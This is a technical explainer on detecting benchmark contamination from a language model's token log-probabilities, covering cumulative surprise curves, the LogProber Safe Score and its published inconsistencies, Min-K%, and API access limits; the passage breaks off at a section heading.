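# Log-probability curves as a test for memorised benchmark questions

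## What token probabilities can show about a memorised question

A log-probability curve shows how well a language model predicts a text, from its first word to its last. Researchers use these curves to look for benchmark questions that a model has memorised. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and the share that a model answers correctly is the usual measure of its ability in a field such as mathematics, programming or law. This measure depends on the questions being new to the model. They are not new if the model's training data contains benchmark questions, answers or both, which is called contamination.

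### Why a leaked question spoils a score

A model trained on a question and its answer can produce the answer by recall, and its score doesn't show how much came from recall and how much from ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares this to giving students the problems and solutions before an exam. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks drawn from real bug reports in open-source software. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three other models, from three companies, for traces of these tasks. All three reproduced the original human-written fix, or exact details of the problem text, for at least some tasks. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

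Researchers get the cleanest measurements of how contamination inflates scores by contaminating models on purpose. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch and inserted benchmark questions into the training text a known number of times. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 52% on questions left out of the training text, 68% on questions that appeared four times and 95% on questions that appeared 144 times. The omitted questions came from the same seven benchmarks in the same proportions, so exposure is the only plausible source of the gap.

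In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave four public base models (models trained on general text but not tuned as assistants) a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep generating text after the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers, and even reproduced a typo in the original. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, the model's average score over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first to last of the four. This adjustment probably lowers the score too much, since the model might have solved some of those items unaided, but it also still gives credit for any leaked items that the probe failed to detect.

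Contamination can inflate benchmark scores without changing the ranking of models much. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, ranked 47 public models on the original questions of four benchmarks and again on paraphrases. The two rankings correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. In models deliberately trained on the test questions, the accuracy gap in favour of the original wording was about 19 percentage points larger than in the clean base models. The ranking of the public models probably changed little because most of them had a similar amount of contamination, which raised their scores together. The sample includes no models newer than the generation of Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, and the ERNIE result shows what happens when one model has far more contamination than its rivals.

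Benchmark questions can leak into training data without any bad intent. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four routes: web scrapes that include the benchmark files, blog posts and teaching materials that repeat the questions, fine-tuning sets with similar questions and answers, and deliberate inclusion to raise a score. A developer can look for leaks by searching the training text for runs of words that also appear in the benchmark. In *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) searched the training data of two model families this way and found that even a single occurrence can matter.

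Most developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot run that search. They have to infer from the model's behaviour whether it was trained on a text, a task known as membership inference. This is second best to searching the data, which Singh and colleagues chose partly because earlier work had found the indirect methods inaccurate. The most obvious sign in a model's behaviour is recitation, as with ERNIE, but a model may retain a good deal about a text without ever reciting it. Fainter traces show up in token probabilities. In experiments on a small model, Pythia-410M, *No Memorization, No Detection* (2026) found that a measure based on token probabilities beat chance in 26 of 27 conditions, while a method that compares the model's generated outputs did so in 7.

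### From token probabilities to a curve

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position in a text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A researcher can therefore score an existing text without generating any new text, by feeding it to the model and recording, at each position, the probability given to the token that actually came next.

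The natural logarithm of that probability is the token's log-probability. It is zero when the model was certain of the token and negative otherwise. Reversing the sign gives a quantity that is easier to think about, the surprise:

sᵢ = −ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the token at position i, and the bar means "given all the tokens before it". The unit is the nat. A token with probability 1 has a surprise of 0, one with probability 1/2 has 0.69 nats, and one with probability 1/100 has 4.6. Surprises add up along a text, and the running total after k tokens is

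Sₖ = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ

Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the total surprise of a text's tokens is minus the logarithm of the whole text's probability. The cumulative curve plots the running total against token position. It never falls, because no token's surprise is below zero.

Perplexity summarises the surprise over all n tokens in one number, exp(Sₙ/n), the exponential of the average surprise per token. A perplexity of 10 means that the average surprise was the same as if each token had been one of ten equally likely options.

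Low surprise can be a sign of memorisation because each step of ordinary training on text is meant to reduce the loss, which is the average surprise of the training text. Training on a question therefore tends to make that question's tokens more probable. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) accordingly uses average token loss as its most basic way of detecting training text.

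The average doesn't show where in the text the improbable tokens are. *LogProber* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024), the central method in this area, uses the shape of the curve instead. The paper illustrates this by comparing the opening of Dante's *Divine Comedy*, "When half way through the journey of our life", with its own paraphrase, "Once at the middle of the voyage of my life". The table below compares the two lines using invented probabilities and treats each word as one token.

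| Famous line (probability) | Surprise | Running total | Paraphrase (probability) | Surprise | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When (0.01) | 4.6 | 4.6 | Once (0.01) | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| half (0.005) | 5.3 | 9.9 | at (0.02) | 3.9 | 8.5 |
| way (0.3) | 1.2 | 11.1 | the (0.3) | 1.2 | 9.7 |
| through (0.5) | 0.7 | 11.8 | middle (0.02) | 3.9 | 13.6 |
| the (0.9) | 0.1 | 11.9 | of (0.8) | 0.2 | 13.9 |
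| journey (0.95) | 0.1 | 12.0 | the (0.5) | 0.7 | 14.5 |
| of (0.99) | 0.0 | 12.0 | voyage (0.01) | 4.6 | 19.2 |
| our (0.98) | 0.0 | 12.0 | of (0.4) | 0.9 | 20.1 |
| life (0.99) | 0.0 | 12.0 | my (0.1) | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| | | | life (0.3) | 1.2 | 23.6 |

The curves for the famous line and its paraphrase are fairly close over the first four words. Thousands of sentences begin with "When", and even a model that has memorised the line cannot yet predict which one will follow. A few words later only one well-known continuation remains, so the model gives each further word of the famous line a probability near 1 and the curve flattens. The paraphrase has the same meaning, but there are no repeated copies from which the model could have learned its exact wording. Grammar makes some of its words easy to predict (such as "of" after "middle"), but the content words still add several nats each. After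 the fourth word, the famous line adds 0.2 nats in total and the paraphrase adds about 10.

Perplexity would also separate these two lines, at about 3.8 against 10.6. But it doesn't show the flattening in the curve for Dante's line, which suggests recall. An unmemorised sentence in which every word added 1.3 nats would have the same perplexity, but its curve would climb in a straight line.

The Dante pair illustrates an easy case, because the line has circulated for centuries, whereas a benchmark question may have only a handful of copies online. "Voyage" is also a rarer word than "journey", so part of the gap between the two curves would probably appear even in a model that had never been trained on Dante.

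### Contamination, memorisation and confidence

Contamination, memorisation and confidence are easy to confuse, but any of them can occur without the others. Contamination means that the training data includes benchmark questions. Memorisation means that the trained model predicts a particular text far better than comparable text it has not seen. Confidence means that the model gives its answer in a particular response a high probability.

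Contamination without lasting memorisation is the best documented of these cases. Bordt and colleagues inserted questions up to 144 times during an early stretch of training, then continued training on clean text. After roughly 12 billion further tokens, their smallest model was no more accurate on the contaminated questions than on others. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also found that the effect grows with repetition and can fade, although its results suggest that the effect of the most concentrated exposure may not fade completely. A log-probability curve can only reflect what the model has retained, so it can miss a question the model has forgotten. That matters little when checking whether a score is inflated, but it is a failure when auditing the training data.

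A model can complete a text word for word even when that text is not in its training data under the definition used. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) defines membership in the training data by shared runs of tokens. If the run must be as long as the whole text, only a verbatim copy counts, but if it can be shorter, near-copies count too. A flat curve may therefore come from a lightly edited version of the benchmark question. For most purposes that is still a leak, but a search for the exact wording would not find it.

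Low surprise is not yet memorisation, either. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, point out that a model can add two numbers correctly without having met that sum before. They measure memorisation against a second, reference model that stands in for general knowledge of how such text runs. If p̂(x) is the probability that the model under study gives to a text x, and p(x) the probability from the reference model, their estimate of memorisation in bits comes to

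max(0, log₂ p̂(x) − log₂ p(x))

The result measures only how much better the model predicts the text than the reference model does, so it is zero when both predict it equally well, however low the surprise. Morris and colleagues also predict that most modern models train on too much data for membership inference to be reliable on an average text. The curve method therefore has to rely on a benchmark question being copied across more web pages than an average text.

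Confidence causes the most trouble in practice, because the answer is the obvious place to look for a leak. A model that has memorised a question with its answer will give the answer a high probability, but a model can also be confident without having memorised anything. Yax and colleagues ask what comes next in the sequence "17817817817817817". Many models put nearly all their probability on "8" because they continue the pattern, although this question is very unlikely to have been in their training data. Strong models are also confident on many benchmark questions they have not memorised, so detectors that examine only the answers cannot distinguish memorisation from other causes of confidence.

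The wording of a question is better evidence of memorisation than the answer, because it contains arbitrary details that can't be worked out. One item in the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short and much-quoted psychology test, begins "A bat and a ball cost £1.10 in total" and adds that the bat costs £1.00 more than the ball. A model could confidently answer that the ball costs five pence either because it can do the algebra or because it has memorised the item. But algebra can't predict the bat, the ball or the £1.10, and the question works just as well with a scarf and a hat, as in a version used by Yax and colleagues. If a model predicts such details with near certainty, the natural explanation is that it was exposed to the text or to something very close to it.

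High token probabilities make it likely, but not certain, that the model has seen a question. Some parts of a question follow from the rest. After the joint price of a bat and a ball, for example, "How much does the ball cost?" is easy to predict. Repetitive text, such as the digits in the 178 example, also becomes more predictable as it goes on. Qin and colleagues make the general objection that low loss need not imply memorisation. The definition addresses this by comparing the question with similar ones that the model has not seen.

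### Earlier checks and the terms of the experiments

Researchers were scoring question text before LogProber. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, and compared the average log-probability of each subject's question text with accuracy on that subject. If the questions had been memorised, accuracy should have been highest on the subjects with the most predictable text. The correlation was negative, at −0.43 without solved examples in the prompt and −0.56 with them, and they concluded that the exact questions had not been memorised. However, each data point averages a subject with at least 100 test questions, so a few memorised ones would barely affect it. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, applied the same check to LLaMA3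 8B and Phi-4. They were reassured to find no positive correlation between question entropy (in effect, average surprise) and score, but memorisation lowers entropy and raises scores, so it would produce a negative correlation. Li (2023), in *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity*, compared the average surprise of a benchmark with that of two sets of similar texts, one probably in the training data and one written after the model's release. For GPT-3 and three LLaMA models, the passages of three reading-comprehension benchmarks and the news articles of a summarisation benchmark looked memorised, while a sample of MMLU quizzes gave no clear sign of memorisation. However, new articles may surprise a model simply because they describe new events, and the method gives only one result for a whole benchmark. LogProber, which followed in August 2024, scores each question separately.

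To test whether such a detector works, researchers need to control which questions are in the training data. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of chosen texts, lets them do this with little compute. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At a very low rate, a model can train on a question many times and hardly change. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, whose number depends on a setting called the rank. For their experiments on MMLU, Yax and colleagues used QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a compressed copy of the model.

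Suppose an experimenter plants 100 questions in this way and holds back 100 similar ones, and the detector flags 50, of which 45 were planted. Precision is the share of flagged questions that were planted, here 0.90. Recall is the share of planted questions that the detector flagged, here 0.45. Both change with the threshold for raising a flag. AUROC, which does not depend on any one threshold, is the chance that the detector ranks a random planted question above a random held-back one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) used AUROC to evaluate about the simplest possible probe, the log-probability of a single token at a fixed position, on texts from inside and outside the training data of OLMo-7B-Instruct. The probe was weak, good for triage at most. One token carries little information about a text, while the cumulative curve uses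 every token.

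## Getting the log-probabilities of a question

Anyone who can run the model can get the curve with a few lines of code:

1. Copy the question exactly as the benchmark published it, including punctuation, line breaks and mathematical notation.
2. Split it into tokens with the model's own tokeniser.
3. Run the model once over the whole sequence without generating anything (a forward pass).
4. At each position, read off the log-probability of the token that actually comes next.
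5. Reverse the signs and add the values up from left to right.

One pass is enough because the model makes a prediction at every position of the text it reads, using only the tokens up to that point. Its raw output at position i is a list of scores, one for each token v in the vocabulary. Writing z(v) for these scores, the log-probability of the actual next token is

ln p(xᵢ₊₁ | x₁, …, xᵢ) = z(xᵢ₊₁) − ln Σᵥ exp z(v)

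The output at position i is the model's prediction for the token at position i + 1. A program that ignores this shift pairs every token with the wrong prediction, so the curve will climb steeply even for a text the model has memorised.

One pass gives the whole curve, so reading only a single point, as the probe in *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* did, saves almost no computation. The probe's weak result may slightly understate how well it works, because the two data mixtures used as unseen text were built for later models and probably share some text with OLMo-7B-Instruct's training data.

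### Wording and prompt format

Small differences in wording can change the curve. The bat-and-ball item first appeared in dollars, for example, while Yax and colleagues used a version in pounds. A model that had memorised only the dollar version would give the pound sign a low probability, and the curve would jump there. The benchmark's original data file is the safest source, because copying from a PDF can change quotation marks, spaces and formulas.

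For multiple-choice benchmarks, the auditor can include the answer options after the question and still look at the question's part of the curve separately, because later text cannot affect the predictions for earlier tokens. The wrong options are useful evidence because their writers made them up, and a model can rarely work them out from the question. But websites often reorder the options or drop their letters, so a leaked copy may match the question but not the options. The auditor should leave out the answer key, because a capable model can predict the right answer without having seen it in training.

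Text placed before the question can change every prediction that follows. Chat models normally receive text in a template that marks where the user's and assistant's turns begin. A web page that leaked the question would not contain these markers, so raw text is the natural choice when looking for leaks from web data. When Yax and colleagues planted questions in a model's training data, they removed the usual instruction header so that the model would learn each question from its first word. If the leak came from fine-tuning on conversations, the template may be the better match.

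Putting part of the question in the user's turn and looking for the rest in the assistant's reply is a worse mistake. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by cutting documents off at many positions and checking whether the model's most likely next token was the true one. It was at 74.1% of positions with plain text, and at 72.6% when the text was placed at the start of the assistant's own turn (known as prefill). When the text was in the user's turn, the figure was 1.6%, presumably because the model was answering the text instead of continuing it.

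Base models are the easiest to audit, since they have only learned to continue text. But most published scores belong to instruction-tuned models, and the auditor should test the model whose score is in doubt. A leak that entered during instruction tuning leaves no trace in the base model. If both versions are public, comparing them roughly shows when the leak happened. Traces of earlier training mostly seem to survive instruction tuning. Lau and colleagues applied their audit, which works from text alone, to eight instruction-tuned models. Its AUROC for single documents was at most 0.03 lower than for the matching base models, except in one case, where it fell from 0.792 to 0.722.

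Curves from models with different tokenisers do not line up token by token. Suppose one tokeniser keeps "middle" whole and the model gives it a probability of 0.02, a surprise of 3.9 nats. Another tokeniser splits it into "mid" and "dle", and its model gives them probabilities of 0.04 and 0.5. The surprises are 3.2 and 0.7 nats, so the word adds the same 3.9 nats to both curves, but the second curve spreads them over two tokens and has half the average surprise per token. To compare two models, an auditor can plot the running total against characters instead of tokens.

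### The first token

A model predicts each token from the tokens before it, so it makes no prediction for the first token of a text. The usual remedy is to put a start-of-text token before the question, so that the model predicts the question's first token as the start of a new document. Some models use the separator between documents in their training data for this purpose. OpenAI's *Create completion*, the reference page for an older interface, explains that a model given no prompt will generate as if from the beginning of a new document.

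vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, always returns the value "None" for the first token of the prompt. FuriosaAI's *OpenAI-Compatible API with Logprobs*, a guide to software with the same feature, gives the reason that this token has no prior context. If the prompt begins with a start-of-text token, the "None" belongs to that token and the question's first word has a proper value. If not, the "None" belongs to the first word, and the curve can begin only at the second.

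A program must not turn this "None" into a zero, because a log-probability of zero means that the model gave the token a probability of 1. Opening words are usually hard to predict, so leaving one out can change the total by several nats. The auditor should therefore treat the first token the same way in every text. Only some tokenisers add a start-of-text token by default, and printing the token list before running anything will show whether one is present.

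vLLM can also return the most likely alternatives at each position, next to the token that is actually there. The auditor has to look up the actual token by its identifier. A program that takes the most likely token instead will plot the model's favourite guesses, and the curve will look too flat for every text.

### Which models give the necessary probabilities

Yax and colleagues call LogProber a "black box" method, meaning that the auditor needs neither the training data nor the model's weights. The auditor still needs the model's probability for every token in the question, which is text the auditor supplies rather than text the model generates. Lau and colleagues call this "gray-box" access and keep "black-box" for services that return only text.

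Most commercial services do not give this access. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the current chat interface can return log-probabilities for output tokens, with up to 20 alternatives at each position, but not for prompt tokens. GPT-5.4 returned output log-probabilities only with reasoning switched off, and reasoning cannot be switched off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. If the same rule applies to these two models, they return no log-probabilities.

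OpenAI's older completions interface could provide the log-probabilities the method needs, because its "echo" setting returned the prompt along with the completion and log-probabilities could cover both. OpenAI later stopped allowing "echo" with log-probabilities for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and kept the combination only for two base models, davinci-002 and babbage-002. In 2023 OpenAI labelled the interface "legacy" and said it had no plans to release new models on it. The reference page still includes the three models, but OpenAI's November 2026 list of upcoming shutdowns does not, probably because OpenAI has already shut them down.

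The other large providers have not been more open. Lau and colleagues write that frontier models' interfaces expose little or no log-probability information, and that major providers increasingly restrict it. In 2025 Anthropic's interface offered none for Claude, while Google's interface for Gemini could return log-probabilities for generated tokens. In an older case, described in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, the developer Jiri_Podivin got an error message when requesting them from Gemini 2.0 Flash through Google's OpenAI-compatible interface, which did not support them.

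The full procedure therefore needs a model with public weights. Among 2026 models, it can run on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base. The largest need a server with several GPUs. A hosting service may also work. The request format for Weights & Biases' hosted service includes a setting for prompt log-probabilities, but the auditor should first check that it works for the chosen model.

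### Working from samples or text alone

Where a service returns no probabilities, Yax and colleagues suggest estimating them by sampling, and warn that this costs more computation. The auditor gives the model the question up to some position, asks for the next token many times, and counts how often the true one comes up. If the true token has probability p and the auditor takes N samples, the standard error of the estimated surprise is roughly

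√((1 − p) / (pN))

With 100 samples, the error is about 0.01 nats for a token with probability 0.98, 0.1 nats for one with probability 0.5, and 1 nat for one with probability 0.01. A token with probability 0.01 also has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 samples, which makes its estimated surprise infinite. Sampling can therefore confirm a flat stretch of the curve with few samples, but it measures a steep stretch badly. A 40-token question needs 40,000 samples at 1,000 per position, whereas direct access needs one forward pass.

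Some services return log-probabilities only for generated text. On these, a cheaper method is to request one token after each part of the question and look for the true token among the alternatives. In the prompt-format test by Lau and colleagues, the true token was among the 20 most likely at 91% of positions with plain text, but at only 13% when the text was in the user's turn. On a service that accepts only chat messages, most of the curve would therefore be missing. Sampling has the same problem, since it also requires the model to continue the auditor's text.

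Lau and colleagues designed their own audit, published in November 2026, for services that return only text. They give the model a document up to a chosen position and record whether its next token is correct. Then they repeat the query with excerpts from three similar documents in the same dataset placed in front. On unseen text, the excerpts usually help. On memorised text, they more often disrupt a continuation that the model already knew. If n₊ predictions change from wrong to right and n₋ from right to wrong, the score is

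S = n₋ / (n₊ + n₋)

and a high score suggests that the dataset was in the training data. Only about a tenth of positions change at all, so random positions would waste most of the queries. The audit instead picks up to 16 positions where the preceding words also occur in the excerpts, and it prefers the longest matches. This takes at most 32 queries per document, or 3,200 for a sample of 100 documents.

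On 11 open base models with known training data, the audit separated seen datasets from unseen ones with an AUROC of 0.952. Average surprise reached only 0.585, and the best method with access to log-probabilities reached 0.961. The audit's AUROC was lower, at 0.780, for single documents, which are closer to the problem of testing one question. The unseen datasets were also mostly newer than the seen ones, and a classifier that used only the wording, without any model's output, reached 0.718 at the dataset level.

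To remove this shortcut, Lau and colleagues fine-tuned models on randomly chosen datasets. On these models, the audit's AUROC was 0.858 for datasets and 0.706 for documents. Average surprise did better on documents, at 0.808, although recent fine-tuning favours methods that measure how closely a model fits a text. They also tested the audit on two datasets that a text classifier could tell apart perfectly. The audit could not separate them when the model had trained on both or neither, but separated them almost perfectly when it had trained on only one. This is good evidence that the score depends on whether the model trained on the text rather than on differences in style.

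The audit of five commercially served models cost at most $133 in total and found nothing conclusive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 mostly answered in an assistant's voice, even with prefill, and produced the true token at only about 1% of positions. Three changed predictions in a single document gave Opus 4.5 the maximum score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, the datasets most likely to have been in training scored close to control texts from 2026.

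MMLU scored no higher than the controls on any of the five models, but the models may still have seen it. Strong models already predict such familiar text so well that the excerpts change few predictions, which makes the audit less sensitive as models improve. The audit also relies on prefill, which some providers have withdrawn for their newer models.

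## Turning the curve into a score

A benchmark can have thousands of questions, so an auditor needs to reduce each curve to a number that a program can rank or compare with a threshold. In 2024, Yax and colleagues fitted a formula to the curve and used its two parameters as measures of familiarity. In 2025, they replaced these with a single number, the Safe Score, calculated from the area under a rearranged version of the curve.

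Two invented ten-token texts illustrate what the formulas measure. In the "recalled" text, which roughly follows the pattern of a memorised question, the first token has a surprise of 5 nats, the second 3 nats and each of the other eight 0.1 nats. In the "steady" text, every token has a surprise of 2 nats, so the cumulative curve is a straight line. Real unseen text is more uneven, but the steady text makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

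### The 2024 version: fitting an exponential

The 2024 version works with cumulative log-probability, which is the cumulative surprise with its sign reversed, so the curve falls instead of rising. The fitted formula is

f(x) = −A(1 − e^(−Bx))

where x is the position in the text. The formula starts at zero and falls towards −A. The parameter B sets how quickly it levels off: by x = 1/B it has covered 63% of the distance. A memorised question should have a low A, because the model finds little of it surprising, and a high B, because the surprise stops early.

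Before fitting, the curve needs scaling so that long and short questions are comparable. The obvious way is to divide both axes by the number of tokens, so that x runs from 0 to 1 and the curve ends at minus the average surprise. The published averages fit this reading. For a model that had not trained on the test questions, log A averaged 2.09 and log B averaged −0.43, so A was about 8.1 and B about 0.65. A curve with these values ends at about 3.9 nats, which is plausible as an average per token but far too low as a total for an unseen question.

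For the recalled text, a least-squares fit gives A ≈ 0.86 and B ≈ 10, a curve that is almost level after the first few tokens. The steady text has no best fit. Its scaled curve is a straight line with a slope of 2 (ignoring the sign), and the formula gets closer to that line as A grows and B shrinks, if their product stays near 2. The pairs A = 20, B = 0.1 and A = 200, B = 0.01 both stay within 0.1 nats of the line. The fitted value of A for a straight curve therefore depends mostly on when the fitting program stops.

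Either value of A is high enough to suggest an unfamiliar text, so the difference between them doesn't matter much. But a text with a surprise of 0.1 at every token also has a straight curve, so it would get a high A and a low B even though the model predicts it almost perfectly. The auditor would also need a rule for combining the two parameters, for example when both are low.

### The 2025 version: the area under a sorted curve

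The Safe Score needs no fitting. The most plausible reading of the method has four steps:

1. Sort the surprises of the N tokens from smallest to largest, so that s₍₁₎ ≤ s₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ s₍N₎.
2. Compute the running totals of the sorted list, Cₖ = s₍₁₎ + … + s₍ₖ₎.
3. Add up all N running totals and divide by N. This is the area.
4. Take the natural logarithm.

In one line,

Safe Score = ln[(C₁ + C₂ + … + C_N) / N]

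Yax and colleagues use the natural logarithm of the area as the score because the areas for contaminated and uncontaminated questions differ so widely. They treat a score below 1, which corresponds to an area below e (about 2.72), as a sign of contamination. They found this threshold by experiment.

For the recalled text, the sorted running totals are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.8, then 3.8 and 8.8. They add up to 16.2, so the area is 1.62 and the Safe Score is 0.48. For the steady text, the totals are 2, 4 and so on up to 20. They add up to 110, so the area is 11 and the score is 2.40. The method therefore flags only the recalled text. The invented probabilities used earlier give a score of 0.90 for Dante's line, just under the threshold, and 2.13 for its paraphrase.

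Sorting greatly reduces the weight of the most surprising tokens. The smallest surprise is included in every running total, but the largest is included only in the last, so it adds just 1/N of its value to the area. If the recalled text opened with a surprise of 15 nats instead of 5, its area would rise by only 1, to 2.62, and its score would be 0.96, still below the threshold. This is useful for detecting memorised questions, because their opening words remain surprising.

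Sorting also discards the positions of the surprising tokens. If the 5 and the 3 came at the end of the recalled text, its score would still be 0.48, although its original curve would be flat at first and then rise steeply. The Safe Score measures whether a few tokens account for most of the surprise. In a memorised question those tokens will usually be at the start, but an unseen question with one strange name in an otherwise predictable sentence has a similar sorted curve.

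Economists draw the same kind of curve for incomes, sorted from poorest to richest, and summarise it with the Gini coefficient G, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and approaches 1 when one person has nearly everything. With s̄ for the average surprise and G for the Gini coefficient of the surprises, the area is exactly

(s̄ / 2) × (N + 1 − N·G)

The recalled text has an average surprise of 0.88 and a G of 0.73. If the same total surprise were spread evenly over the ten tokens, the area would be 4.84 and the Safe Score would be 1.58, above the threshold. The score therefore depends on the average surprise, how unevenly it is spread across the tokens, and the length of the text.

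### An inconsistency in the published method

The four steps above are a reconstruction, because the main text, figure and pseudocode of the 2025 paper disagree. In the main text, Yax and colleagues sort the cumulative values and then sum them. Sorting has no effect, because cumulative surprise never falls, so the values are already in order, and reordering them would not change their sum anyway. This version therefore gives the area under the original curve, and it omits the division by length.

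The pseudocode sorts the individual log-probabilities, which does change the curve, but its ascending order does not match the paper's figure. Log-probabilities are negative, so ascending order puts the most surprising tokens first, and the curve would climb steeply and then flatten. In the figure the flat part comes first, which requires descending order.

The last steps of the pseudocode are also ambiguous. They divide the sorted values by the length, apply a function called "cumulative_sum" and take the logarithm. In most programming languages, a function with that name returns a list of running totals, so taking the logarithm would give another list, not a single score. If the function returns only the final total, sorting the values has no effect and the score is the logarithm of the average surprise.

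The table shows how much the choice of order changes the area for the two invented texts. The recalled text has the same area in the original order and the pseudocode's order because its largest surprises already come first.

| Calculation | Recalled text | Steady text |
|---|---|---|
| Area with smallest surprises first | 1.62 | 11 |
| Its logarithm | 0.48 | 2.40 |
| Area in original order, or largest first | 8.06 | 11 |
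| Its logarithm | 2.09 | 2.40 |
| Average surprise | 0.88 | 2 |
| Its logarithm | −0.13 | 0.69 |

With a threshold of 1, only the first calculation separates the texts. The area in original order flags neither, and the logarithm of the average flags both.

The paper doesn't link to code that would settle the matter, and there appears to be no public repository. But the published scores rule out most of the interpretations. On the language model Llama 7B, the average Safe Score was −0.40 for the well-known questions of the Cognitive Reflection Test and 2.64 for newly written versions of them.

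If the score were the logarithm of the average surprise, 2.64 would mean about 14 nats per token. Llama has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and a model that gave each the same probability would have a surprise of ln 32,000, or 10.4 nats. So Llama would have to predict ordinary English questions much worse than uniform guessing does, which is not credible.

The average score of −0.40 rules out the original order. At least one question must have scored −0.40 or less, which means an area of at most 0.67. In the original order, the first token counts in full because it is part of every running total, so its surprise could be at most 0.67 nats. The model would have had to give the question's first word a probability of at least 51% before reading anything. Leaving out the first token hardly helps, since the second is almost as hard to predict. Very few texts that begin with "A" continue with "bat".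 With the largest surprises first, the same limit would apply to the most surprising token in the whole question.

Leaving out the division by length also fails, because the area could then never be smaller than the total surprise, and 0.67 nats is far too little for an entire question. The remaining option is the area with the smallest surprises first, divided by the length. It also matches the figure, and is probably what Yax and colleagues computed.

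An auditor who copies the pseudocode and takes the last running total will get the logarithm of the average, without any error message. *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (Chang, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2024) reports the average surprise of Pythia-12B, an open model with known training data, on unseen texts from six sources, including program code, scientific papers and web pages. The averages ranged from 1.72 to 2.51 nats per token. Their logarithms are all below 1, so this mistake would make a typical unseen text from any of these sources count as contaminated. A correct program returns 0.48 for the recalled text and 2.40 for the steady one, so running both is a quick check.

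### Longer questions get higher scores

Dividing by the length once does not make the Safe Score independent of length. There are N running totals, and the totals themselves grow with N, so their sum grows roughly with N². If all N tokens have the same surprise u, the area is

u(N + 1) / 2

and the score is below 1 only if u is less than 2e/(N + 1). At 30 tokens the limit is 0.175 nats, so the model must give every token a probability of at least 84%. At 100 tokens the limit is 0.054 nats, or a probability of about 95%.

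Memorised questions have more uneven surprises than this, which loosens the limit, but the effect remains. The next table shows longer versions of the two invented texts. The recalled text still opens with 5 and 3 nats, and every later token has 0.1 nats.

| Tokens | Highest equal surprise that is still flagged | Score of recalled text | Score of steady text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.494 | 0.48 | 2.40 |
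| 30 | 0.175 | 0.65 | 3.43 |
| 50 | 0.107 | 1.02 | 3.93 |
| 100 | 0.054 | 1.64 | 4.62 |

In the recalled text, the model gives every token after the second a probability of about 90%, regardless of the text's length. Yet the method flags the text as memorised at 30 tokens and misses it at 50. Many benchmark questions are longer than 50 tokens, especially programming tasks and questions with answer options.

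The gap between the two texts doesn't shrink with length, so the score can still separate memorised from unseen questions of similar length. But short questions tend to look more contaminated than long ones, so using one threshold for all lengths, or ranking questions of mixed lengths, can mislead. The same question can also get different scores from two models just because one tokeniser splits it into more pieces. Comparing the same questions in the same model before and after fine-tuning, as Yax and colleagues also did, avoids both problems.

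A simple correction is to divide the area by (N + 1)/2 as well. The steady text then scores 2 at every length, and the recalled text scores 0.29 at 10 tokens, 0.12 at 30 and 0.10 at 100. These scores are weighted averages of the surprise, with the smallest surprises weighted most heavily. The threshold of 1 would no longer apply, so the auditor would need to find a new one.

### Average loss and Min-K%

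Most other detectors start from the same list of surprises and differ in which tokens they count. The simplest uses the average surprise, or loss. It ranks the recalled text (0.88) as more familiar than the steady one (2), but the five-nat opening accounts for more than half of the recalled text's average.

Min-K%, a widely used detector from 2023, averages only the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. If M is the set of those tokens, the score is

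(1 / |M|) × Σ sᵢ, over the tokens i in M

where |M| is the number of tokens in the set, and a low score suggests training text. The reasoning is that unseen text usually contains a few words that the model finds very improbable, while a text from the training data is less likely to. A common choice for K is 20.

Min-K% uses only the most surprising tokens, which the Safe Score nearly ignores. On short texts this difference can reverse the result. With K at 20, Min-K% uses two of the ten tokens in each invented text. It gives the recalled text a score of 4 and the steady text a score of 2, so the recalled text looks less familiar. The same error occurs in the Dante example, where the famous line scores 4.95 and the paraphrase scores 4.61.

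The opening matters much less in long texts. In a recalled text of 200 tokens, Min-K% would average the two opening tokens with 38 others that have a surprise of 0.1, giving a score of 0.30, well below the steady text's 2. Min-K% may therefore work well on articles and book excerpts but poorly on short benchmark questions.

A later variant, Min-K%++, adjusts each token's score for how predictable the text is at that point. It subtracts the mean log-probability over the whole vocabulary from the actual token's log-probability and divides the result by the standard deviation. A token with a log-probability of −3 nats then counts as less unusual where the model spreads probability over many tokens than where it puts most of it on a different token. The method needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary, which a cumulative curve does not contain.

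### CAMIA: measuring how the surprise changes

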